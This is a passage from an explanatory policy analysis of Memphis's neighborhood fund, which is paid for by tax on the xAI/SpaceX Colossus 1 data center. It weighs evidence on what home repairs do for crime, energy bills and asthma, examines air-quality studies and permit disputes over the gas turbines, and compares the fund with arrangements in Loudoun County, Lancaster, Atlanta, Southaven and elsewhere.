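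The researchers used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change on blocks that got repairs with the change on blocks that didn't. Suppose crimes fall from 10 to 7 on a repaired block and from 10 to 9 on a similar unrepaired one. The repaired block has 70% of its earlier crime, and the unrepaired block has 90%. Dividing 0.7 by 0.9 gives 0.78, so crime on the repaired block is 22% lower than if it had followed the unrepaired block's trend.

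South and colleagues found that each additional repaired home on a block was associated with a 21.9% drop in total crime, with assaults down 19% and robberies down 22.6%. Most blocks had little crime, averaging 0.884 reported crimes a quarter, so the drop amounts to about 5.6 fewer crimes over more than seven years.

Owners who apply for help may live on blocks that differ from the rest of the city, so the researchers ran a second comparison using only blocks where a home eventually got repairs. Owners waited an average of 2.58 years for repairs, which gave the researchers a long period beforehand to measure. The drop in this comparison was slightly larger, at 25.4%.

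The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the city didn't choose the homes at random. If crime was already falling faster in the poorest neighborhoods for other reasons, the estimate would include some of that fall. South and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed patterns of this kind. This is more likely because, in a separate calculation, blocks with a single repaired home had 47% less crime than those with none, and it is hard to see how one repair could cause that difference by itself. The suggested explanations are that repairs reduce stress in the household and strengthen ties between neighbors, but the study didn't measure either.

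Home repairs in Memphis may bring a small reduction in crime on some blocks as an added benefit, but the city shouldn't count on the 77 or so fewer crimes a year that the main estimate would imply for 100 repairs on 100 different blocks. Philadelphia's repairs reached a third of its blocks, many of them lined with rowhouses, where neighbors share walls and can see one another's front steps. Houses in Southwest Memphis are mostly detached and farther apart. Philadelphia's reductions in robbery and homicide also came mainly from the blocks with the most crime, and HOPE doesn't choose homes by the amount of crime on their blocks.

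### Energy bills

City officials have promoted home repair as a way to lower utility bills, which are high in Memphis despite low rates, according to The Daily Memphian's *Some Memphis residents struggle with high utility bills*. The best-known test of this idea is a trial in Michigan that the economist Meredith Fowlie and two colleagues published in 2018. They took about 30,000 households eligible for free weatherization and encouraged a random group to apply. Weatherization cut energy use by 10% to 20%, but it cost about twice as much as the energy it saved. Engineers had predicted savings several times larger.

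For a Memphis family that spends $2,400 a year on energy, a similar cut would save $240 to $480. That is about 1% of the zone's median family income, a useful but modest saving. HOPE's effect on energy bills will vary more because its repairs range from new furnaces and air conditioners, which can lower bills, to ramps and fences, which can't. For most HOPE repairs, keeping the house habitable is a stronger justification than saving energy.

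### Do repairs help residents breathe?

The Memphis Flyer quoted Sekander as saying that home repair fixes "the underlying issue for a lot of folks" with asthma. The mechanism behind her claim is well established. Leaks make a house damp, dampness brings mold and cockroaches, and both can trigger asthma. South and colleagues also describe this mechanism, but they didn't test whether Philadelphia's repairs improved anyone's health.

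Two randomized trials come closer to the city's claim. In the first, published in 2006, Carolyn Kercsmar and colleagues studied 62 children with asthma who lived in Cleveland homes with mold. Every family got medical advice and an asthma plan, and a random half were also assigned repairs to leaks, water-damaged materials and ventilation. Over the next six months, one of the 29 children in repaired homes had a serious flare-up, compared with 11 of the 33 others. But some families didn't get the treatment they were assigned. When the researchers compared the groups as first assigned, the rates were 10% and 28%, and with so few children that gap could be chance.

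The other trial, reported in 2007 by Philippa Howden-Chapman and colleagues, was much larger. It covered 1,350 households in low-income parts of New Zealand, each with at least one member who had respiratory symptoms. Half had their homes insulated at once and half after the study. People in the insulated homes had 43% lower odds of reporting recent wheezing, but participants knew whether their homes had been insulated, which may have affected their answers. Hospital admissions for respiratory illness also fell, but the drop could have been due to chance.

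Sekander's claim holds up reasonably well for households where someone has asthma and the house is damp, moldy or cold. Outlier Media's Detroit story describes a woman with lupus whose house needed repairs that included a roof, mold removal and a furnace. "I can breathe, literally and figuratively," she said afterward. Her repairs cost nearly $30,000, more than HOPE would pay.

The claim is much weaker for "a lot of folks." If HOPE repairs 100 homes with 2.5 people in each, it will reach 250 people. About 8% of Americans have asthma, so about 20 of those people would have it, or perhaps 40 if the rate near Colossus 1 is twice the national one. If all 20 live with mold and benefit as much as the Cleveland children did in the more cautious comparison, about four fewer people would have a serious flare-up in the first six months. Home repairs also don't change the outdoor air, which KeShaun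 Pearson blames for aggravating his relatives' respiratory illnesses, according to Mother Jones' *Memphis wants to be the "Digital Delta." Its residents want to breathe* (2026).

The city could improve health more with the same $2 million by giving priority to damp homes where someone has asthma. Both trials chose households where someone had breathing problems, but HOPE's reported criteria do not include health. The advisory board's repair proposal, as LaGrone described it, was closer to the research.

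The fund's $125,000 for cooling and air quality equipment, which Tom's Hardware lists separately from HOPE, will reach more people than the home repairs. At $200 per device, it would buy one device for each of 625 homes. However, an air purifier needs new filters and doesn't fix the leak that causes mold.

Memphis could also do its own study of whether the repairs work. In Sjostrom (2023), *Ground-truthing Energy Burden in Memphis and Shelby County, TN*, a county housing official proposed something similar, a study of energy costs and mental health alongside a local repair program. For HOPE, the city could ask every applicant about asthma attacks and utility bills, ask again a year later, and compare the households that got repairs with those still waiting. If more households in equal need applied than the city could afford to help, choosing among them by lottery would make the comparison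 much stronger. One year would include only about 20 people with asthma, too few to draw conclusions from, but several years of records might be enough.

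## Whether the money answers residents' objections

The fund is a better answer to decades of neglect in Southwest Memphis than to pollution from the data center. It pays for repairs that many residents need, but its size doesn't depend on how much harm the site does. The best evidence so far suggests that Colossus 1 added only slightly to air pollution that was already bad, though the measurements have large gaps.

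### What each side argues

Mayor Young made his fullest case in the City of Memphis newsletter of June 2025. He argued that the neighborhoods around the site had gone without real investment for decades, and that mold and lead paint were harming children in their homes. He said taxes on the data center would pay to fix this, and the city would hold the company to every environmental rule. When MLK50 asked him that summer about the continuing opposition, he said that spending on things people had been calling for could "ease some of those concerns." In September 2026 he told a panel in Washington that the alternative was to "put a fence around our communities" and stay out of the global economy, according to WKNO's *TN Politics* (2026).

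Much of this applies even to someone who wishes the data center were somewhere else. SpaceX owes the tax either way, and refusing the repairs wouldn't close the data center.

Elon Musk expects the opposition to fade. He said in November that data centers are unpopular where people don't have one yet, while Memphis was "booming", with full restaurants and hotels and some workers earning twice what they had before, Townhall reported. People do often fear an unfamiliar kind of building more than one they have lived beside, but there is no sign yet that opposition in Memphis is fading. Political analyst Otis Sanford told WKNO in June 2026, two years after the project was announced, that complaints had spread from Southwest Memphis to many other people in the region. Hundreds of residents turned out in October to support a moratorium, though they may not represent the wider public, because people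 who are content with the data center have little reason to attend a council meeting.

Some supporters of the fund mainly object to its size. The Rev. Melvin Watkins, who wanted more than 25%, told MLK50 that the area had "borne the weight of industry for decades" and that this was the moment to invest in it. A Memphis Flyer commentary supported writing a share into law but called 25% arbitrary, with no basis in Memphis precedent.

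Others reject the bargain. At a council meeting in March 2026, some speakers called the revenue "blood money", according to Hoodline, which credits the Commercial Appeal. Easter Knox, who felt that even taking the city's survey was like giving in, told MLK50, "You can't make nothing good out of a bad thing." LaTricea Adams, who runs the environmental justice group Young, Gifted & Green, wrote in *Memphis must demand more from industrial polluters* (2026) that if a company's business model depends on exploiting a Black city, "we don't want them here". In Truthout, a Whitehaven pastor called development "extraction", however large the investment, if it doesn't put health and environmental protection at its center.

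These critics have a fair objection that a bigger fund wouldn't answer. If a factory is making people sick, its neighbors can reasonably want it to stop rather than pay them. Knox worries about giving in, partly because of what accepting help would imply. But HOPE's reported terms don't require anyone to drop a complaint or lawsuit against SpaceX, so a homeowner can accept a new roof and keep opposing the turbines.

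### Air quality near Colossus 1

South Memphis had no government air monitor for more than a decade, so there is no direct record of its air quality before and after Colossus 1 opened. Researchers have had to combine computer models, satellite data and short rounds of testing.

The most reassuring study comes from University of Memphis researchers, who described it in The Conversation's *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*. They modeled how the emissions the company had reported to the county would spread to Boxtown, 2.5 miles east of the site, and Riverview, 6.8 miles northeast. They estimated that fine particles, which can get deep into the lungs, would rise by about 1%. Satellite readings from before and after the site began operating on September 1, 2024, showed no significant change in these particles. Two days of lab measurements in June 2025 closely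 matched the model for several pollutants.

The model depends on the company's own figures and assumes the turbines run normally. The lab's equipment could not detect trace levels of benzene and some other chemicals. The city's June 2025 air tests, which may be the same measurements, did not cover ozone. According to the Memphis Flyer, xAI called the results reassuring, while the Southern Environmental Law Center called the analysis "flawed" because it left out ozone, already a known problem in Memphis.

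A satellite study of a different pollutant was more worrying. Chow (2025), in *We Are the Last of the Forgotten*, an investigation for TIME, tied the data center to surges in pollution. University of Tennessee researchers had found that average nitrogen dioxide levels rose 3% after June 2024, according to Blavity's summary. Peak levels rose 79% right around the data center and 9% in Boxtown. The researchers attributed the changes to gas-burning sources in the area, including xAI's turbines, so the 79% doesn't measure the turbines' effect alone.

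Both studies can be right because nitrogen dioxide comes straight from burning gas, so a short peak beside the turbines can be large while the yearly average a few miles away barely changes. The 9% is more relevant than the 79% to a resident of Boxtown.

Residents then took their own measurements. From November 2025 to March 2026, Memphis Community Against Pollution and a national research group ran low-cost monitors at three sites, two in southwest Memphis and one in Southaven. Average fine particle levels at all three were above the federal annual limit of 9 micrograms per cubic meter, and the average in the Westwood and Whitehaven area was above 15 (Stephenson, 2026, *Community air monitoring project finds South Memphis is regularly exposed*). MLK50 described the readings as above the daily limit, but that limit is 35 micrograms per cubic meter.

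The Shelby County Health Department said the readings couldn't be compared with federal standards because the monitors don't meet federal requirements. It also questioned the integrity of the data, while the researchers maintained that they had "valuable evidence" of chronic exposure (Stephenson (2026), in *Shelby Co. Health Department Questions Integrity of Community Air Monitoring Report Data*). The researchers had tested their monitors beside government ones for a month, which partly answers the objection. A separate weakness is that they compared four winter months of readings with a yearly limit. The department planned to reopen an official South Memphis monitor in June 2026, and a year of its readings would settle much of the dispute.

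The community report doesn't identify where the particles came from, but a planned analysis of wind data is meant to find out. If the University of Memphis estimate is roughly right, most came from somewhere other than Colossus 1. For example, if the air had 15 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter and the data center caused 1% of that, shutting it down would lower the level to about 14.85. Meeting the federal limit would take a 40% cut. But the company's turbines in Southaven were also running by that winter, and the earlier study didn't cover them.

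Older industry had already left the area with serious health problems. Mother Jones reported that Boxtown's cancer risk from air pollution is four times the national average. In July 2026 the company said local air quality "continues to meet or exceed EPA standards", according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas* (2026). But the University of Memphis researchers, whose findings were otherwise favorable to the company, said fine particle levels were already above the national limit.

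### Turbines and permits in late 2026

News reports often treat the company's turbines as one group, but the Memphis and Mississippi sites have different permits and different legal disputes.

| | Colossus 1, Memphis | Southaven, Mississippi |
|---|---|---|
| Most temporary turbines reported | 35 | 69 |
| Turbines covered by a local or state permit | 15 | 41 |
| Company's plan for the temporary turbines | Backup only, once the site has enough grid power | Remove them all by July 2027 |
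| Main legal challenge | Appeal of the county's air permit, July 2025 | NAACP lawsuit in federal court |

The company started running turbines at Colossus 1 before it applied for air permits. Jacobs reports in *EPA shuts down xAI's off-grid turbine loophole at Colossus data center* that a local rule let generators operate for up to 364 days without one. The law center argued that this broke the federal Clean Air Act, but the county health department disagreed. Young said in June 2025 that the site had 21 turbines, not 35, and that all were legal. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made clear that temporary turbines need federal permits too, which supports the law center's reading.

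Young's newsletter said the company was paying for two new substations and that the turbines would then be used only in emergencies. There appears to be no public count of how many turbines were still running at Colossus 1 in late 2026, or for how many hours. The hours matter because 15 turbines that run a few days a year pollute far less than 15 that run all the time.

Most of the current legal fight is about Southaven, where the turbines power Colossus 2. The company had removed 11 of the 69 turbines by August (The Daily Memphian, *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven*). On October 30, a federal judge ruled that building the permanent gas plant there had likely violated Mississippi's air rules (The Daily Memphian, *Federal judge disagrees with Mississippi regulator, lets lawsuit against SpaceX proceed*). In November, the state regulator held a hearing and upheld the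 permits it had issued (The Daily Memphian, *Mississippi regulator affirms SpaceXAI turbine permits*).

The Southern Environmental Law Center (2026) released a report estimating that the 41 permanent turbines in Southaven could cause $30 million to $44 million in health damage a year, at least nine times the Community Benefits Fund. But the estimate is a projection published by a group that opposes the project, and it doesn't cover Colossus 1, whose taxes pay for the fund. No similar estimate seems to exist for Colossus 1.

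### Home prices

On October 7, 2026, county assessor Javier Bailey released a study of whether data centers had affected property values and rents in Memphis. It found that they hadn't, according to The Daily Memphian's *Data centers had little impact on Memphis home prices, assessor reports*. Bailey himself was more careful, saying that so far "we have not measured any devaluation" in the neighborhoods nearest to the site.

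A study like this can easily miss a moderate fall in prices. If an assessor compares 100 sales near the data center with 100 sales of similar houses elsewhere, and prices within each group typically vary by 40%, chance alone could produce a gap of about 11% between the two averages. A real loss of 10%, or $9,000 on a $90,000 house, could therefore go unnoticed.

Colossus 1 had also been running for only about two years. Prices nearby already reflected the refinery, the steel mill and the power plant, so one more industrial site may have made little difference to buyers. The same data center might affect prices more beside a quiet suburb.

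National research is consistent with Bailey's finding but has similar limits. A Realtor.com study compared 43 ZIP codes where large data centers opened between 2019 and 2025 with similar places that didn't get one. It found no significant difference in price growth over the first two years, according to Tom's Guide's *Living near an AI data center might not hurt your home's value*. But it used averages for whole ZIP codes, which can hide losses on the streets closest to a data center. A National Association of Realtors study, which mapped about 1,500 data centers and surveyed more than 2,300 agents, found that effects varied widely by place (WYSO's *As data centers spread, not all U.S. housing markets react the same* (2026)).

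On this evidence, the city doesn't owe homeowners near Colossus 1 money for lost home value. The study is weak evidence about health, because buyers can't see nitrogen dioxide and may not factor it into what they pay. It also gives little support to Musk's case. If the boom he describes had reached the houses near the site, their prices should have risen faster than prices elsewhere.

### Does the money reach the people harmed?

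Boxtown's objections did much to bring about the fund, but its residents are a small share of the people in the area that benefits. Smart City Memphis (2025), a local blog, put Boxtown's population at 2,865, out of 43,764 in the 38109 ZIP code, and reported that half of Boxtown's residents earn less than $25,000. If 100 home repairs were distributed across the ZIP code by population, six or seven would be in Boxtown. The blog argued that the city should go door to door in Boxtown and let families there set the priorities.

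That would be right if the fund were compensation for living beside the data center. But much of the pollution came from other industry, and it extends beyond Boxtown. Riverview, which the University of Memphis researchers describe as a known pollution hot spot, is too far away to qualify for HOPE. The city's five-mile zone is a compromise between helping the nearest neighbors and helping a larger area with old houses and dirty air.

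Within the zone, HOPE aid doesn't depend on how much pollution a household breathes. A family living next to the turbines gets nothing if its roof is sound, while a family four miles away with a bad roof could get $25,000. This is sensible for a housing program, but it is a poor way to compensate people for pollution.

### Can house repairs make up for harm to health?

Young is right that some of the worst air people breathe is inside their homes. Research on home repairs and asthma supports him for damp and moldy houses. For a child with asthma in such a house, fixing a leak may well do more good than removing a source that adds 1% to outdoor particles.

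But only about 100 households would get that benefit in the first round. Spread over everyone in the ZIP code, the whole $3.26 million comes to about $74 a person. Air quality equipment and health care grants, the items closest to residents' complaints about pollution, make up about 5% of the fund in Tom's Hardware's breakdown.

The fund's size also has no connection to the amount of harm, because property tax depends on the value of the servers:

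- If SpaceX doubled the value of its servers and ran them on grid power, the fund would double, even though the turbines polluted less.
- If it kept its old servers and ran the turbines every day, the fund would shrink as the servers lost taxable value, while pollution rose.

Memphis funds the program with a share of a tax it was already collecting. A true compensation fund would estimate the damage and charge the company for it. Using existing tax money was much quicker and didn't require anyone to prove what had caused an illness, but without a damage estimate, nobody can say whether $3.26 million is too much or far too little.

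Compensation is also easier to accept when people have agreed to it. Truthout's *Memphis Locals Raise Health Concerns as Business Group Pushes Musk Data Center*, a republished ProPublica investigation, reported that the public had no input before the site opened. The building was already zoned for industry, and xAI did not seek a tax break. That made the fund larger, but it also meant residents did not get a public review that might have let them bargain before the company arrived.

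Greg LeRoy, who directs the watchdog group Good Jobs First, warns that developers can use community benefits to "whitewash bad deals" (LeRoy (2026), in *‘Community Benefits’ from a Hyperscale Data Center are a Mighty Tall Order*). He was writing about agreements between companies and neighborhood groups, often for projects with large tax breaks, so his warning only partly applies to Memphis. Taxes fund the city's program, so it doesn't depend on SpaceX's goodwill, but officials and the company can still cite the repaired houses when asked about the turbines.

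### The October vote and the will to regulate

On October 20, 2026, about four weeks before the city announced the HOPE money, the council rejected a moratorium on new data centers in a 6-6 vote. The moratorium would have lasted one year according to CBS News, or 18 months according to Mother Jones. The council instead passed a 135-day pause, which CBS reported some members said they hadn't had time to read. The moratorium's sponsor, Councilwoman Jerri Green, who was also running for governor, said the council had "failed the citizens of Memphis". Before the vote, KeShaun Pearson had said that elected officials had "completely abdicated" their responsibility to protect residents.

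Sanford told WKNO that some council members opposed a moratorium because the tax revenue would go elsewhere, while others thought the council could write new rules without a pause. The first concern was realistic because Southaven is just across the state line. If the company put the $1 billion in new servers from the earlier example in Mississippi instead, Memphis would lose about $5.4 million in first-year tax. But the moratorium wouldn't have stopped existing data centers from operating, so it put none of Colossus 1's current taxes at risk.

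This incentive would exist without the neighborhood fund. If the council repealed Ordinance 5953, the city could spend all of the tax on its general budget, and would have slightly more reason to welcome the next data center. The fund could still weaken regulation by making residents or their council members less willing to object, but there is little sign of that in the votes. Eleven of the council's 13 members voted for the fund in 2025. Unless the membership has changed, at least four of the six who supported the moratorium had also supported the fund.

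City leaders had also become more demanding while the tax money was coming in. By June 2026 they were pressing SpaceX to build the wastewater recycling plant it had promised, a push Sanford attributed to public pressure. The city also isn't the main regulator of the turbines, because the county health department enforces air rules in Memphis. The concern that tax money might soften enforcement therefore applies at least as much to the county, which also taxes the site.

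Young's administration presented its first home repair plan on July 21, before the moratorium Wittenberg described cleared its first council vote in August, so the order of events doesn't show that the city announced HOPE to calm people down after the vote. Young was also starting a re-election campaign that fall, and a popular program would help him whatever his reasons for creating it.

The pause matters more for what the council does before it ends. If the 135 days are counted from the day of the vote, they end on March 4, 2027. Young's working group on data center guidelines has 90 days from October 9, or until January 7. The council would then have eight weeks to turn the group's advice into law, and passing an ordinance in Memphis takes about six.

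## How other places share data center money with residents

When Mayor Young presented the first spending plan in July 2026, he said cities "all across the country" were studying what Memphis had done. The Tri-State Defender suggested that the ordinance could become a national model. One clear advantage over the alternatives is that a city can reserve money for a data center's nearest neighbors without the company's consent, even after the site has opened. But the rule would raise little in a state that doesn't tax servers, or in a city that has already discounted the data center's tax bill. A contract with the developer can also include terms that a share of the tax can't, such as noise limits.

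### Loudoun County: the money goes to everyone

Loudoun County, Virginia, near Washington, says it has the highest concentration of data centers in the world, and it treats the tax on them as general revenue. *Workloads, Watts, and Where They Land* (Rizer, 2025), a presentation from the county's economic development office, reports that data centers bring in 38% of the county's general fund while using less than 3% of its land. The Royal Examiner reported that the revenue should reach $1.3 billion in 2027.

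The county board spends the money on schools, roads and other services, and has also used it to lower tax rates. Bader's *Data Centers Provide Property Tax Relief for Homeowners* quotes a county statement saying that the property tax rate would probably be more than $1 per $100 without data centers, instead of 80.5 cents. By that estimate, the owner of a $600,000 house saves at least $1,170 a year. Even so, the Blue Ridge Leader reported that the average homeowner's bill would rise by about $141 in 2026 at an unchanged rate, because home values had gone up.

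People who live beside a data center get the same tax rate as everyone else in the county, and some think it is a bad trade. Debbie Neuhaus-Palmer, a retired teacher, said she would pay up to $1,500 more a year in property tax if that would stop the data centers, according to Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026).

Cutting the tax rate, as Loudoun does, would do very little for Southwest Memphis. Colossus 1 is only about 2% of the city's tax base, so using the $3.26 million this way would lower the city's rate by roughly 1.4 cents per $100 and save the owner of a $90,000 house about $3 a year. The same money can repair about 100 homes and also pay for the cleanup and grants.

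Memphis's 25% share would be just as awkward in Loudoun. A quarter of $1.3 billion is $325 million a year, so nearly a tenth of the general fund would go to the areas around data centers in one of the richest counties in the country. A city that copies the ordinance would need to choose its own percentage, based on how much of its budget comes from data centers and how badly the neighborhoods around them need the money.

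Loudoun is better prepared than Memphis for a fall in revenue. In 2023 it created a Revenue Stabilization Fund, and the administrator's budget for fiscal year 2026 proposed $47.7 million for it, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*. The original proposal was to set aside about 10% of data center tax revenue, use the money when receipts fell below forecast, and refill the account within three years, Data Center Dynamics reported.

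A reserve of that size can cover a 10% shortfall for one year, but it can't make up for a permanent loss of revenue. The county's budget director, Megan Bourke, told Marketplace that officials would then have to raise revenue or cut spending. The Loudoun Coalition, a citizens' group, wants the county to act sooner. Its *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026) calls for ending the growing dependence on data centers and using "excess" revenue from them to reduce new debt.

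Memphis could also keep 10% of its neighborhood fund, or $326,000, in reserve. If SpaceX stopped replacing its servers and the fund fell from $3.26 million to $1.6 million, as in the earlier estimate, that reserve would cover only about a fifth of the drop. A larger reserve would mean fewer repairs now, which is hard to justify while roofs are leaking.

### Contracts with developers

A community benefits agreement is a binding contract in which the city or local groups agree to support a project, or at least not oppose it, in return for promises from the developer, according to Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development*. A city's leverage usually comes from approvals the developer needs, such as rezoning or utility hookups.

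World Resources Institute's *Powering Progress* describes the agreement in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, as the first known public agreement for a data center. The Lancaster council scheduled its vote on the 20-year agreement for November 20, 2025, according to WHP 580's *Lancaster Council Votes on Data Center Agreement* (2025). The developer, Chirisa Technology Parks, plans two campuses and gets no tax breaks from the city.

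Chirisa and the other owners will pay $20 million, half to a fund for economic development and half to a fund for clean energy and sustainability. The City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement* sets out the schedule. The owners pay each fund $2.5 million when they arrange construction financing and another $2.5 million within 30 days of starting operations. These payments total $20 million if the owners make them once for each campus. The first $250,000 was due when the city approved the contract.

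Lancaster has several ways to enforce the deal:

- **Missed payments.** The city can sue, or draw on a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if the owners don't. It may also charge interest.
- **Broken operating rules.** The owners get 30 to 60 days to fix the problem. After that, the city can ask a court to order them to comply or even to stop operating.
- **A sale.** A buyer has to take on all the obligations.

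The Memphis council, by contrast, can legally skip a year's allocation. But Memphis's first-year fund is more than three times Lancaster's average of $1 million a year, and it can grow if SpaceX adds servers.

Both of Lancaster's funds serve the whole city, not just the people nearest to the data centers. Neighbors benefit more from the operating rules. The campuses can't be louder than the existing background noise at nearby homes, can't test generators on Sundays, and can each use no more than 20,000 gallons of water a day. Ordinance 5953 has no such rules. Boxtown residents who mainly object to the turbines would benefit more from a contract limiting the turbines' hours than from a larger repair fund.

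The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* compares ten agreements between local governments and data center developers. It found no decibel limit in Lancaster's agreement and said the city could complain about noise only once every two years.

A Memphis-style rule would have raised less in Lancaster, because Pennsylvania doesn't levy property tax on business equipment. The quarter share would have come only from the tax on land and buildings, whereas servers account for most of Colossus 1's tax bill. New York, Illinois and several other states also exempt such equipment, so their cities have more reason to negotiate a fixed payment.

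Frederick County, Maryland, negotiated a much larger sum from Catellus, the main developer of a campus on the site of an old aluminum smelter, and announced the deal on September 1, 2026. Conduit Street's *Frederick Secures $110M Community Benefits Agreement for Data Center Campus* (2026) lists items that add up to $111 million, including $40 million for a community center and recreational space, $30 million for an elementary school and $5 million for a solar project to lower energy bills in nearby Adamstown. Catellus would also cut the planned development by almost 20%. The agreement was still in public review in September.

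The $111 million is over 30 times Memphis's first-year fund, but the campus would also be much larger. Catellus, the developer, expects the finished site to bring the county about $215 million a year in taxes and fees. If the county set aside 25% of that, or about $54 million a year, the total would pass $111 million in a little over two years. The developer's projection may be optimistic, but a modest share of the tax over 20 years can still be worth more than a large payment at the start.

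In other places, the developer's payment is small compared with the tax break that comes with it. The Federation of American Scientists found that Cedar Rapids, Iowa, will get $18 million for a community fund but give back an estimated $529 million in property tax over 20 years, or about $29 for every dollar in the fund. In Festus, Missouri, the developer's $40 million in community payments depends on an abatement that forgives all the tax on its equipment for five years and most of it for another 20. The federation advises cities to add up the tax they would forgo and ask for at least that much in return.

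In Festus, people who live within 1,000 feet of the site can sell their homes through a buyout program until three years after the city issues an occupancy permit. The program suits residents who want to move away from a data center, while HOPE is designed to help people stay.

Few of these contracts deal clearly with a shutdown. Marysville, Ohio, can recover up to three years of taxes if operations stop for more than a year, and a lien secures the debt. In Lancaster, the payments depend on the campus being financed and opening, so the owners would presumably owe nothing further if they never built it. Several people the federation interviewed didn't know of any data center that had closed, so cities have had no chance to test these terms.

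Memphis had little leverage in 2024 because xAI didn't ask for rezoning or a tax break. It had somewhat more in March 2025, when the council sold the company 13 acres, and could have more with any future site that needs the city's approval. The guidelines that Young's working group is drafting could require a contract in those cases. The city could also keep the tax share, since local officials told the federation that these agreements should supplement ordinances rather than replace them.

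### Atlanta's tax districts

In a tax district, the growth in property tax stays in the area where it occurs. Suppose the property in a district is worth $1 billion when the city creates the district and $1.4 billion ten years later. Tax on the first $1 billion still goes to the usual budgets, while tax on the other $400 million pays for projects in the district. At a tax rate of 1%, the projects would get $4 million a year. The city can also borrow against future growth to start building sooner.

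The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the Atlanta City Council voted 13-2 in 2026 to extend six of these districts as part of Mayor Andre Dickens's plan for poorer neighborhoods. The districts will run through 2055, and the city hopes to raise $5.5 billion for housing, transit and other projects, according to WSB-TV. That averages roughly $180 million a year. The money comes from growth in the value of all kinds of property, not just data centers.

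The council must approve each district's project list. Before borrowing, the city must also get approval from the school board, the Fulton County Commission or both, because growth in their tax revenue would help repay the debt. Critics said the extension would take billions of dollars from schools and the county over three decades. Councilmember Liliana Bakhtiari, who voted no, worried that renters and longtime homeowners would be pushed out as their neighborhoods improved.

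A district drawn around the old Electrolux factory in early 2024 could have collected far more than the Community Benefits Fund does, if state law allowed it to include tax on equipment. Nearly all of the value at Colossus 1 was added later, so most of the city's $13 million a year would count as growth, as would most of the county's $12.5 million if the county took part.

Borrowing would make such a district more binding than Ordinance 5953, because a later council would have to repay the bonds. Borrowing would also be risky if most of the money came from a single data center. If SpaceX stopped replacing its servers, the city's $13 million could fall to about $3.9 million within two years, but the debt payments would stay the same. Atlanta's plan is safer in this respect because its districts contain many properties, and buildings don't lose value as quickly as computers.

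### Half-price Starlink

On June 30, 2026, SpaceX announced discounts on Starlink, its satellite internet service, for people around its data centers, whom it called "our neighbors in the Memphis area" in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware. New residential customers pay nothing upfront for equipment. The basic plan costs $27.50 a month instead of $55, and existing customers get the discount automatically, according to *SpaceX Brings Huge Starlink Discounts to Memphis Amid Data Center Controversy* (Rivera, 2026).

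A household on that plan saves $330 a year. TechSpot reported roughly 2,000 subscribers since the announcement, in a city of more than 250,000 households. If all the subscribers have the basic plan, the discount is worth about $660,000 a year, or a fifth of the Community Benefits Fund. It probably costs SpaceX less than that, because the satellites are already in orbit and some of these customers wouldn't have paid full price.

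Unlike the city's program, the offer includes people in Southaven and doesn't require anyone to prove a low income or accept a lien. But it only helps people who want satellite internet, which a family with cheap cable or fiber service may not need. Critics called it a publicity stunt. SpaceX alone sets the terms, and nothing in the reported offer requires it to keep the price down, whether or not the data centers stay open.

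### Southaven's negotiated fees

Mississippi will waive sales, corporate income and franchise taxes on SpaceX's development in Southaven, across the state line from Memphis, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. At Mississippi's general sales tax rate of 7%, the tax on $1 billion of servers would normally be $70 million, about seven times what Memphis would collect in city property tax on the same servers over three years.

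Southaven and DeSoto County have also agreed to substantially reduce xAI's property taxes through what the Mississippi governor's office calls "fee-in-lieu agreements", under which a company pays a negotiated fee instead of the full tax. A state official said xAI hadn't asked for special treatment, according to the Magnolia Tribune. Any data center the state certifies can get the sales tax exemption, but the local fees are specific to xAI's projects.

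The amount of those fees does not appear to be public, and there is no apparent sign that Southaven reserves any of the money for the people nearest to the site. The governor's office said the revenue would support police, fire protection, schools, parks and other services that benefit the city. Without the contracts, it is unclear what the company would owe if it closed a building or stopped replacing its servers.

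Southaven could set aside a share of the fees, but the company's tax discount would make that share smaller. If the full tax on a site were $30 million and the company paid a third of that, a 25% share would be $2.5 million instead of $7.5 million. Southaven residents live close to dozens of gas turbines, so they have at least as strong a claim to a neighborhood fund as people in Southwest Memphis.

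### Has any city copied Memphis?

Of these places, only Memphis reserves a fixed share of data center tax for the surrounding area.

| | Who pays | Who decides | Is it binding? | Who benefits | If the data center shrinks or closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Memphis** | City, based on SpaceX's tax | City council | No, the council votes each year | Memphis residents within five miles | The fund shrinks |
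| **Loudoun County** | Data center owners, through normal taxes | County board | No, the board sets a yearly budget | Everyone in the county | A reserve covers a short dip |
| **Lancaster** | Developer and later owners | City and local partners | Yes, for 20 years | City residents, with operating rules for neighbors | Campuses never built probably pay nothing |
| **Atlanta** | Property owners in six districts, through normal taxes | Council, plus school board or county for borrowing | Partly, since the city must repay any bonds | Poorer neighborhoods | Little effect, because many properties contribute |
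| **Starlink offer** | SpaceX | SpaceX | No | Subscribers in Memphis and Southaven | SpaceX decides |
| **Southaven** | SpaceX, through reduced fees | City and county | Probably, by contract | City and county residents generally | Terms not public |

Young said other cities were studying the ordinance but didn't name them, and there is no clear evidence that any has copied it or published a formal study. The Federation of American Scientists reviewed 42 local data center measures from across the country, most passed in 2026. It classed 14 as moratoriums and 23 as zoning rules, and described none that set aside tax money for the surrounding neighborhoods.

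Young could still be right that other cities are looking at it. Nearly every local official the federation interviewed had wondered how other places were handling data centers, and most relied on informal calls to find out, which leave no public record.
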